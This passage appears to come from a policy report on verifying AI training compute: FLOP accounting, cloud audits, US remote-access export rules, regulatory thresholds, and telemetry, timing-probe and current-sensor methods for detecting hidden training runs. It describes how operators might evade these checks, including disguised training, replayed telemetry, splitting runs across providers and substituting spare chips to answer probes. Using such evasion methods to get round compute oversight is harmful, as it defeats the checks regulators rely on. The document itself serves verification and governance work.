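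There may be an innocent reason why the hardware logs show more computing than the finished model's parameter and token counts imply. When a machine fails, the developer restarts training from the last saved copy of the weights and repeats whatever the chips had done since. Developers also abandon runs that go badly. The logs include this repeated and abandoned work, which the parameter and token counts leave out.

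Reinforcement learning widens the gap further. The model writes answers, and the software adjusts the weights to favour those that score well. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. If the model writes ten answers for every one that the developer trains on, the total is 26 FLOP per parameter for each token in the training set, over four times what the simple rule gives. The EU's estimate is meant to include such work. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers have to count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the initial training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how complex designs make training compute harder to estimate, and the need for standard methods.

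PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers may use either approach if the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. They must also record how they made the estimate, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For the 400-billion-parameter model, 30 per cent is 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP. An error of that size doesn't affect whether this model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, because it is above on any reasonable estimate. But the margin is too wide for an auditor to tell whether the chips also trained a second model.

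Comparing the two estimates is most useful when different companies hold the underlying figures. If a developer rents its chips, it knows the token count and the cloud provider knows the chip-hours, so both companies would have to falsify their records consistently to produce a false total. A developer with its own data centre controls both sets of figures and can make them agree.

### Proof by subtraction

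Compute accounting uses these estimates to look for undeclared work. The auditor subtracts the verified work from the total. According to Scher and Thiergart, the operator then has to show that too little unverified chip time is left for a violation.

Over 90 days, 20,000 chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the auditor has confirmed that the 400-billion-parameter training run took place as declared. To subtract the run from this total, the auditor must estimate how many chip-hours 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP should take, which again depends on utilisation. The run would take 25 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation and 20 million at 50 per cent.

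The auditor's assumption can be too low or too high. If it assumes 40 per cent and the operator's engineers secretly manage 50, the operator has 5 million chip-hours to spare, enough for another 9×10²⁴ FLOP, or about three and a half times what Google needed for PaLM. If the auditor assumes 50 per cent and an honest operator manages only 40, the auditor finds 5 million unexplained chip-hours and wrongly suspects a hidden run.

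Baker and colleagues would rather risk the false alarm. They would have the auditor assume the best utilisation achievable in practice, based on similar jobs and theoretical models of the hardware. To make false alarms less likely, an operator that fell short could get technical help to reach that level. In a treaty between rivals, this help would improve the other side's AI programme, but Baker and colleagues think the gain would be limited because training runs already commonly reach about 50 per cent utilisation.

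The 7,000 chips that serve customers are a bigger problem. When a language model writes its answer token by token, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so their utilisation can be legitimately low. If these chips ran at 10 per cent, and the operator secretly found a way to serve the same customers at 20 per cent, it would need only 3,500 of them. The other 3,500 could train at 40 per cent for the whole quarter and do 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP. Every declared answer would be real, but the hidden run would still exceed the EU's threshold. To detect it, the auditor would need a way to tell training from inference, or an independent measurement, such as a power meter reading.

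An auditor could measure the operations that the chips actually performed instead of assuming a utilisation, but the operator could then attribute any excess over the declared total to recomputation. In the declared training run, repeating the full forward pass could explain an excess of 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest capping how much recomputation an operator may claim. The cap would place almost no burden on inference, which doesn't normally repeat operations, but banning recomputation altogether would place a heavy burden on training.

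The error also grows with the size of the site, while the legal threshold stays the same. Colossus 2, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could do about 4.7×10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Even if an auditor explained 95 per cent of that, which would be very good by the standards of these estimates, the remaining 5 per cent would be 2.3×10²⁶ FLOP, nearly four times the 20,000-chip operator's total for the quarter. Subtraction is therefore good at ruling out a secret run that would have taken up much of a site, but poor at ruling out one that is small for the site and still above the legal threshold.

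Auditors can shrink the remainder without measuring it more precisely. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing some chips into small groups whose links to the outside are too slow for them to join a large training run. The auditor can then leave those chips out of the sum, however efficiently they work. This depends on training methods not changing, and developers are getting better at training over slow connections.

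### Auditing a cloud provider

For developers that rent their chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits". The cloud provider links its allocation logs and bills to each customer, applies the FLOP formula to every job, and adds up the results for each customer. It then checks the totals against all the chip-hours it has billed, and reports them twice a year to BIS or to an accredited auditor. Because the method is fairly invasive, they would apply it only to large customers in places where the risk of prohibited use is high. They rate its effectiveness as medium, meaning a sophisticated customer could evade it.

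The check against billed hours would miss a provider that lends chips to a favoured customer without a bill, so an auditor should also compare the billed hours with the number of chips in the building. A training run can also start and finish between two half-yearly reports, since 20,000 chips can train the 400-billion-parameter model in 52 days. Ansari describes a proposal that would work faster, in which the provider keeps a running count of each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. The provider can do this without looking at the customer's data or code.

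A customer can avoid both kinds of check by using several providers. If it rents 2,000 chips from each of ten clouds for 90 days, each provider will calculate about 6.2×10²⁴ FLOP, which is below 10²⁵, although the customer's total is ten times as much. Training one model across ten sites is harder than training it at one, but Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one.

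Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform on which cloud providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. If a customer split its computing across ten providers, their totals could then be added up, but only if the providers recognised that they were serving the same customer. A company that rents through ten subsidiaries looks like ten customers until someone establishes who owns them, so an accurate total requires identity checks as well as FLOP counts.

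### The Remote Access Security Act and the November 2026 rule

For years, American export controls covered the sale of chips but did not directly cover renting them over the internet. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to advanced chips when national security or foreign policy is at risk. The House has passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and the Senate has its own version. The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill from June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

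The administration acted before the Senate did. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access, which it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also applies if the chips' holder starts serving such customers later. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to get a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes an exemption for the recommendation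 systems of online shops and social media companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has about the same TPP with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, because it processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP is roughly 1,700 advanced chips. At that ratio, 12 million TPP would be about 760 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would need just over a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP.

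A limit on TPP is much easier to audit than a limit on FLOP, because TPP measures capacity while FLOP measures work done. To check a capacity limit, the auditor needs the number and type of chips that the customer can use, and can ignore utilisation, recomputation and running time. However, the limit treats a customer that trains day and night the same as one whose chips are mostly idle.

The rule doesn't solve the problem of split work. It adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as one system, so a company that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers would apparently stay under the limit at each while using 7,000 chips. ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving companies in the listed countries must identify their end users, so a regulator could in principle find the ten contracts, but only by comparing the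 providers' records.

If the bill became law, it would bring remote access itself under BIS's authority, whereas the rule works through BIS's power over the chips and depends on what the supplier or holder knows. Morrison Foerster already calls some of the claims in the rule about earlier data-centre deals "contestable". Public comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027.

### The thresholds in force

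Most AI laws that mention computing set thresholds for the amount of work done, measured in FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching that figure. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. In the United States, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

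The hypothetical operator's training run would pass the EU's threshold on its 25th day. It would finish at 3.6×10²⁵ operations, well below the American threshold.

The American figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and also required reports on clusters that could do more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. At the H100's 16-bit rate, reaching that speed would take 100,000 chips. The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that regulators can run such a reporting system, though nobody tested the system on companies with a reason to lie.

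Any such threshold needs rules about what to add up. If one company modifies another's model, the EU guidelines treat the modifying company as the provider of a new model when the modification took more than a third of the original's training FLOP. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* calls this an "indicative criterion". For the 400-billion-parameter model, a modification could use up to 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP without meeting this criterion, which is more than the EU's threshold for a whole model.

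### Does training FLOP still indicate what a model can do?

Lawmakers chose these thresholds because models trained with more computing have generally been more capable. Critics argue that the connection is weakening. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, passes on much of the larger model's performance without repeating its training. If the larger model belongs to another company, most of the computing behind the small model will be in that company's records.

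Developers can also shift computing from training to use. A model may do better on a hard problem if it writes out a long chain of reasoning, or tries many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods. The hypothetical operator's 20,000 chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half. The paper also finds that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none imposes a duty based on inference.

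The hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement. The operator pays for training once but has to pay for extra inference each time someone uses the model. The extra expense makes this approach a poor way to serve millions of people, but it may not deter someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as an attacker looking for a flaw in one piece of software.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining training and inference compute in one measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training FLOP and inference FLOP. With equal weights, a model with a hundredth of the training compute would get the same score if it used a hundred times the inference compute. The paper calls the measure imperfect, and it would also be awkward to audit. A finished model has one training total, which the developer can record, but its inference compute varies with the question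 and the user's settings. A regulator would have to decide whether to count typical use, the most the developer allows, or the most a determined user could arrange.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that FLOP is an indirect measure of danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports thresholds for practical reasons. Regulators can measure the computing used in training and act on it early, while tests of a model's capabilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The paper proposes using such tests to adjust the threshold over time, but not relying on them alone to trigger a pause.

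EU law already uses the computing total as a first filter. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose one. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its parameter count or dataset size, according to *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations* (Paul, Weiss).

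The defence is convincing for the companies at the frontier. They still make the largest training runs, so a regulator deciding whom to examine first could reasonably start with them. It is less convincing for companies that follow a few years later, when a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes much less computing. Scher and Thiergart, who use a training threshold as their own example, expect that size will stop being a good enough proxy for danger, both for this reason and because further training and inference can make an existing model more dangerous.

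These trends also make it hard to agree on whether to raise or lower a threshold. Ansari estimates that the computing used in frontier training runs doubles about every six months, or grows tenfold in 20 months. A regulator that wants to cover only the few largest developers therefore has to keep raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's to 10²⁶, but the largest run listed by Epoch AI is already five times that. If the aim is instead to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. It would then cover more and more companies, and would eventually be smaller than the error in the usage records. The Commission's power to designate smaller models avoids some of this difficulty, but only for models it knows about.

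## Can a chip's own counters show whether it is training a model?

Compute accounting can miss a training run hidden on chips that are supposed to be serving customers. To find such a run, an auditor needs to know what kind of work each chip is doing. The easiest evidence to collect is telemetry, the chips' own measurements of their power draw, temperature and activity, which engineers use to keep the chips running well.

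On Nvidia's chips, software collects telemetry through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML). Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip, so it is the wrong measure of utilisation for estimating FLOP. None of the readings contains a model's weights or data, which makes operators more likely to accept this monitoring.

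### Why training looks different

Inference skips the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) correctly infer that training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference, and that an operator can't avoid this without giving up the training. But the counters don't record tokens, and a chip that serves three times as many tokens will use about as much energy as one that trains. To use the difference, an auditor needs a separate count of the tokens served.

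The training cycle's regular pattern is more useful. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update is the most recognisable part of the cycle. The update moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so the chip spends much of the time waiting for memory and draws less power. In large runs, the chips also stop together to exchange results. During these pauses, an H100's power draw can fall by 80 per cent within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on data-centre power supplies. Inference has no weight updates, and its pace depends on when customers send requests.

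*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives the length of a training cycle on H100s as one to ten seconds. An auditor needs at least two readings per cycle to track it, so one reading per second is enough for cycles longer than two seconds but too slow for shorter ones.

A single snapshot would be much less informative. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte it moved from memory. In 101 of them (35 per cent), the ratio was within the range typical of training. Reading a long prompt is especially similar to training because the model processes many tokens at once in both cases. The number format isn't conclusive either. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, which some people associate with inference.

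### What Rahman and Tajdari tested

Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari, of the University of Virginia, recorded nine NVML counters once a second:

- the shares of time that the processor and the memory were active;
- the amount of memory in use;
- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- the rates at which the chip sent and received data over its link to the host computer.

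They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, and in 421 of those they tried to disguise the training as something else. Another 352 runs were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total.

Their software cut each recording into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each one, such as the average power draw, how much it varied, and how closely each reading resembled the one a few seconds earlier. A random forest, in this case a collection of 400 decision trees, then classified the windows. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and together the trees produce a probability that the chip was training. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups. For each group, they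 built a forest from the other four and tested it on that group.

The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of the windows correctly. It flagged 98.9 per cent of training windows (its recall) and 3.06 per cent of the others (its false-positive rate). A simpler method that only adds up weighted features reached 89.8 per cent accuracy. Much of the evidence is therefore in how the readings vary together.

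They also tested how the classifier coped with things it had not met while they were building it:

| What was new to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A run, but not the type of work | 98.2% |
| A type of undisguised work | 97.6% on average |
| A GPU model | 100% on eight models, over 99% on the ninth |
| A disguise designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% on average |
| Any disguise, including those designed with access | 92.2% on average |
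| The hardest family of disguises | 42.6% on average |

Gargiulo and Kulp later reported an average accuracy of 98.2 per cent for unseen disguises, but that figure is for the whole set of runs.

New hardware was a smaller problem than new behaviour if the classifier had been trained on data from a variety of chips. When Rahman and Tajdari trained one on data from a single consumer card, it was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. An auditor would therefore want recordings from many GPU models, but wouldn't need to build a new classifier for each new GPU.

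For 15 of the 20 families of disguises, the classifier detected at least 90 per cent of cases even when it had not been trained on that family. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several GPUs. Once it had been trained on examples of a disguise, it recognised every later use of that disguise in the tests. An operator's best chance of avoiding detection is therefore a disguise that the auditor hasn't seen, ideally one tested against a copy of the auditor's classifier. An auditor using this method would have to keep its classifier secret and continue looking for new disguises.

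### Why most alarms could be false

A classifier that is right 98 per cent of the time can still produce mostly false alarms. The hypothetical operator has declared that 12,000 chips are used for training, so the auditor is looking for hidden training among the 7,000 that serve customers. Suppose 1 per cent of these (70 chips) are secretly training, and the auditor takes one 30-second window from each of the 7,000.

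At 98.9 per cent recall, the classifier flags 69 of the 70. But it also flags 3.06 per cent of the 6,930 honest chips, which is 212. The auditor gets 281 alarms, and only about a quarter of them are correct. In general:

share of alarms that are correct = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of monitored chips that are training. With the same classifier, 78 per cent of alarms would be correct if one chip in ten were training, and 3 per cent if one in a thousand were. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4 per cent of their classifier's alarms were correct, but about 62 per cent of their runs were training, so an auditor looking for a rare violation can expect a much lower figure.

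The absence of an alarm is much stronger evidence. Of the 6,719 chips with no alarm, on average fewer than one would be training.

Continuous monitoring would produce far more false alarms. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so the 6,930 honest chips would set off about 610,000 false alarms a day. The auditor should therefore judge each chip by many windows together. At the measured rates, a chip that trained all day would set off alarms in about 2,850 windows, and one that served customers all day would do so in about 88. If the errors were spread evenly, an auditor who flagged only chips with alarms in more than half their windows would make almost no mistakes.

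The false alarms probably aren't spread evenly across chips. If a service resembles training in one measurement window, it will resemble training in the next one too. In the worst case, all the false alarms come from the same 212 chips, and repeating the test just flags them again. Measuring on different days and at different levels of demand would help, but how much depends on how strongly the errors cluster.

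Repeated checks also make disguises riskier. If the family of disguises that is hardest to detect were caught in 42.6 per cent of windows, a chip using it would set off alarms about 14 times as often as one used honestly, and the operator would have to keep up the disguise for weeks. However, 42.6 per cent is the average of three versions, and the best of them may be caught much less often.

The auditor can also change the threshold, the probability of training above which the classifier raises an alarm. If a higher threshold reduced recall to 90 per cent and the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent (figures chosen for illustration), 90 per cent of alarms would be correct at a base rate of 1 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a low threshold, to miss as little training as possible, and a cloud provider to prefer a high one, to avoid falsely accusing its customers.

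A low threshold makes sense if the next check is easy to run and uses different evidence, such as the provider's allocation log or an electrical current sensor outside the chip. Suppose this second check confirms 90 per cent of the flagged chips that are training and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of those that are not. The number of flagged chips would fall from 281 to about 73, of which 62 were training.

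An auditor can detect a large violation from the total number of alarms, without identifying individual chips. If the operator diverted 3,500 of its 7,000 serving chips to a hidden run, the number of alarms from one window per chip would rise from about 214 to about 3,570. No plausible error in classifying single chips would hide this increase, as long as the auditor knows roughly how many false alarms the site produces when the operator complies. The false-alarm rate measured in the laboratory may be a poor guide, because Rahman and Tajdari didn't test services that answer many users at once.

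Correctly detecting training may not reveal a violation. A customer who fine-tunes a small model is training, but probably isn't breaking any rule. Conversely, in reinforcement learning, most of the arithmetic can go into generating answers, which a developer can do on separate chips. A classifier would correctly label those chips' work as inference, although it is part of a training run.

### More detailed counters

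Auditors could get more information from a chip by using the tools engineers use to speed up their code. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses Nsight Compute, an Nvidia profiler that records data on each small program the chip runs, including how many operations it does and how many bytes it loads. These numbers depend on the number and width of a model's layers. *Wave* searches for model sizes that fit the numbers to check whether the model is as large as the operator says.

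sept-usc's *Wave*, the project's public code, contains tests for both a minimum and a maximum size. If a model has 8 billion parameters, for instance, the system should accept a claim that it has at least 6 billion and reject a claim that it has at least 10 billion. The minimum is useful to a customer who has paid for a large model and suspects the provider of substituting a small one. A regulator could use the maximum to enforce a size limit, and the tests include an operator that splits its layers into smaller pieces to make the model seem smaller.

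Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave is 87 to 93 per cent accurate, but this figure can't be compared with their own because Wave doesn't try to separate training from inference. They also report that the profiling adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. No operator could run its whole service this way. A brief spot check is more realistic, since the tests of minimum size profile the generation of only two tokens.

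Nvidia's chips since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, also offer an intermediate option. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer set of counters that measure how busy the chip's processing units are. Software can read them every 100 milliseconds, ten times as often as Rahman and Tajdari read theirs, which should be fast enough to follow a one-second training cycle. The counters accumulate continuously, so they also capture short bursts of activity between readings.

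Scher and Thiergart suggest checking whether the weights in the chip's memory keep changing. This is closer to the definition of training, since inference leaves the weights unchanged. They rate this check as feasible within about three years. Operators would find it harder to accept than a temperature reading, because the monitor would need access to the memory that holds the weights.

### Probes that need no trusted counters

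Everything so far assumes that the readings are genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, studied what an auditor could learn if it trusted neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. In their approach, the auditor sends the chip a task and times the answer. A chip that is busy with something else will take longer. They built four such probes:

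| Probe | What the chip must do | What slows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try random inputs until one gives a hash below a set target | Competition for processors and memory |
| Delay function | Do a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the result of the last | Competition for the general-purpose arithmetic units |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | Competition for the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of a language model's arithmetic |
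| Memory test | Compute a hash that needs data from all over a large stored block | Moving the block out of the chip's own memory |

The first two ran on the T4, an older and smaller Nvidia GPU, and the others on an H100. The puzzles took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays. Puzzle times vary a lot because finding a solution is partly luck, so the auditor needs many samples. The delay function's times vary less.

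The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues stored 60 GB of random data on the H100 and asked for its hash at unpredictable intervals of up to two minutes. When they moved the data to the host computer's memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, didn't fit on the chip beside the data, so it pushed some of the data out and caused a detectable delay.

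The three computing probes have to run almost continuously, so they use extra power and slow down the operator's legitimate work. The memory test hardly affects power or speed, but it leaves only 20 GB of an H100's 80 GB for anything else, which would severely limit a chip that serves a large model. The test seems best suited to chips that the operator has declared idle, because it wouldn't interfere with any declared work and any large model in the memory would contradict the declaration.

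The results are less informative for chips in use. Monfared and colleagues tested the probes against models doing inference, so a slow response shows that a chip is busy or full, but not that it is training. They also set no thresholds and measured no error rates, so nobody can repeat the base-rate calculation for these probes.

The probes also don't fully remove the need for trust. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, object that the probes run on the operator's own untrusted hardware. Monfared and colleagues' design can detect an answer from a different model of GPU, but it accepts answers from another GPU of the same model. An operator could therefore use a few undeclared H100s to answer for busy ones.

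### Who controls the readings

The central weakness of telemetry is that the readings come from software the operator controls. The readings are good when nobody interferes. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power figures with a wall meter on one desktop computer, and in ordinary work the two changed by almost the same number of watts. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator could invent the readings, or record the telemetry of an authorised job and replay it while a hidden one runs. A better classifier can't help, because the false readings may match those of a genuine inference job.

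How much this matters depends on whom the auditor is watching. A customer renting chips from a cloud provider usually controls its own programs but not the underlying machine, so the provider can collect the telemetry itself. The provider could use a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's today, for example to check whether a customer who claims to be serving a model is training one. This would also help catch a customer who splits a training run among several clouds, since each provider could identify the part it hosts as training.

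A company or state that owns its data centre controls the whole machine, so Rahman and Tajdari's results apply to it only if the chip protects the readings from tampering and signs them, and if the auditor can confirm that the monitoring software is the approved version. Kimpson and colleagues say that neither the tamper-resistant path for reading the counters nor the verified monitoring firmware exists yet. Until both exist, telemetry from such an operator is a form of self-reporting, though it is more detailed than a log of chip-hours and harder to fake consistently.

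### From eight chips to thousands

Rahman and Tajdari's largest experiments used a single server with eight GPUs, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. The hypothetical operator's declared run uses 12,000 GPUs and a model more than five times as large. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive at that scale because the chips have to exchange so much data. Their finding that disguised training was easier to catch on several GPUs than on one supports this. But the experiments didn't cover communication between servers, which uses different links from communication within a server. They also didn't cover chips made by companies other than Nvidia, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

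Large sites also have an engineering reason to hide the rhythm of training. *EasyRider* gives the example of a run on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 MW while the chips compute and 7 MW while they communicate. Swings of that size can destabilise the grid. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply in each rack that evens out demand on the grid, which should leave the chips' own readings unchanged. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) instead describes a small extra program that consumes power during pauses in computation. In a test on a very large training cluster, the program removed the power swings completely.

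If such a program runs on the GPUs, their power readings will be flatter too. The classifier would still have the memory and data-transfer readings, but it would lose part of the pattern it learned on small servers. The auditor also couldn't treat steady power as a sign of deception, because an honest operator may have smoothed it to protect the grid.

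## Can sensors outside the chip check what the operator reports?

An operator can falsify a chip's counter readings because the operator's own software collects them. Falsifying a measurement of the current in the chip's supply cable would be much harder if the sensor belonged to the auditor. One such sensor is a Rogowski coil, a loop that clips around a cable and detects the magnetic field of the changing current inside, without anyone having to cut the cable or install anything on the chip.

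Baker and colleagues point out that auditors could add sensors outside the chip to hardware already in use, whereas better security inside the chip may mean replacing millions of chips. A sensor is also simple enough for both the auditor and the operator to inspect. The operator has reason to insist on inspecting it, because researchers have used physical traces to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, open design. The operator would scan the sensors and limit what they transmit, and the auditor would seal them in tamper-evident cases.

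The sensor measures electricity, so the auditor has to infer what computing the chip did. Identifying the kind of work depends on how the current varies from moment to moment, while estimating the amount seems to depend on the total energy. So far, the evidence is much better for identifying the kind of work than for estimating the amount.

### Recognising training from the current

Gargiulo and Kulp clipped a Rogowski coil around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, or traces. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three forms of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI conditions, from sorting numbers to sitting idle.

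Their software reduced each trace to 30 features, most of which describe how the signal's strength is spread across high and low frequencies. None depends on how large the current was. A random forest, the type of classifier that Rahman and Tajdari used on telemetry, then classified each trace by whether the chip was doing AI work and, if so, whether that work was training. The test used AI models that were absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier was right for 97 per cent of traces, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "training".

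The sensor could be much slower. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy fell only to 95 per cent, because almost all the useful signal is at low frequencies. A slower sensor would be cheaper and probably reveal less about the operator's model.

The inference traces covered only processing prompts, which is the part of inference that most resembles training. This made the test demanding, but it left out generating answers, which is much of what a chatbot's chips do.

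Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training in three of the four tests. It caught only 48 to 88 per cent in the other test, where a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, was mixed thinly into ordinary inference. The weight update took up about 1 per cent of each five-second trace, so it hardly changed features calculated over the whole trace.

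Adding a rule to detect the update itself, which appears as a brief, deep dip in the current, raised detection to at least 98 per cent. However, the researchers designed the rule for a disguise they already knew, and an unfamiliar disguise may need another rule.

The disguises also slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures. At half speed, the hypothetical operator's 52-day run on 20,000 chips would take 104 days. The disguise that was hardest to detect is poorly suited to training a new frontier model, because it changes few weights. It would be more useful to an operator that wanted to modify an existing model without permission.

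### Looking for departures from declared work

A classifier that looks for forbidden work on the operator's chips must recognise forms of it that the auditor may never have seen. Scher and Thiergart expected that a state could fool many such classifiers, for instance by accepting training that runs 20 per cent slower. They suggested comparing each chip with its own past behaviour instead. While the chip did permitted work, an inspector would review the code and record the power draw. After the inspector left, the auditor would only have to check that the power draw stayed close to this recorded "signature".

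Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on one H200 with a Rogowski coil. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, trained a model, ran inference or did non-AI work. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text. He trained his detector, an isolation forest, only on recordings of these three activities. It repeatedly splits the recordings at random and gives a high score to any five-second window that takes only a few splits to separate from the rest, because such a window is unusual.

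Kimpson set the threshold for flagging a window at the score that 5 per cent of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. Windows began a second apart, and the monitor raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of the last five, so that a single odd window would not trigger one.

On the test day, the chip switched between declared inference and hidden training. Kimpson counted 188 episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In separate tests, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows in each of five kinds of disguised training, none of which were in its training data.

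The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The test included only 28 minutes of text generation and no prompt reading. The monitor raised no alarm in those 28 minutes, but by Kimpson's calculation the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. The hypothetical operator's 7,000 serving chips could therefore set off anywhere from zero to 44,000 false alarms an hour. Its 1,000 idle chips would set off about 120 an hour at the measured rate. An auditor would need far longer recordings of ordinary service before relying on this monitor at a large site.

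An alarm also means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which need not be training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI jobs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Alarms on any undeclared job suit compute accounting, where every such job leaves a gap in the account. But an operator with many kinds of customers would have to declare every kind of work its chips do and let the auditor record it. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not itself prove a violation.

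Kimpson's comparison with ordinary classifiers shows why this effort may be worthwhile. He rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published traces and tested them on his own recordings. The version fitted only to undisguised work completely missed one run in which training and inference shared the chip. The version also fitted to disguised training caught it, but labelled all of the declared prompt reading as training. An auditor couldn't have known in advance which mistake to expect.

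### When the reference recording is wrong

The reference is a set of recordings of declared work. One part trains the detector to recognize declared work, and the other sets the alarm threshold. Kimpson deliberately spoiled each part to test the effect.

Kimpson first used a reference that contained only text generation. It had no data from an idle chip, so the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle. He calls this a loud failure, meaning that the monitor is useless but the auditor can see that something is wrong.

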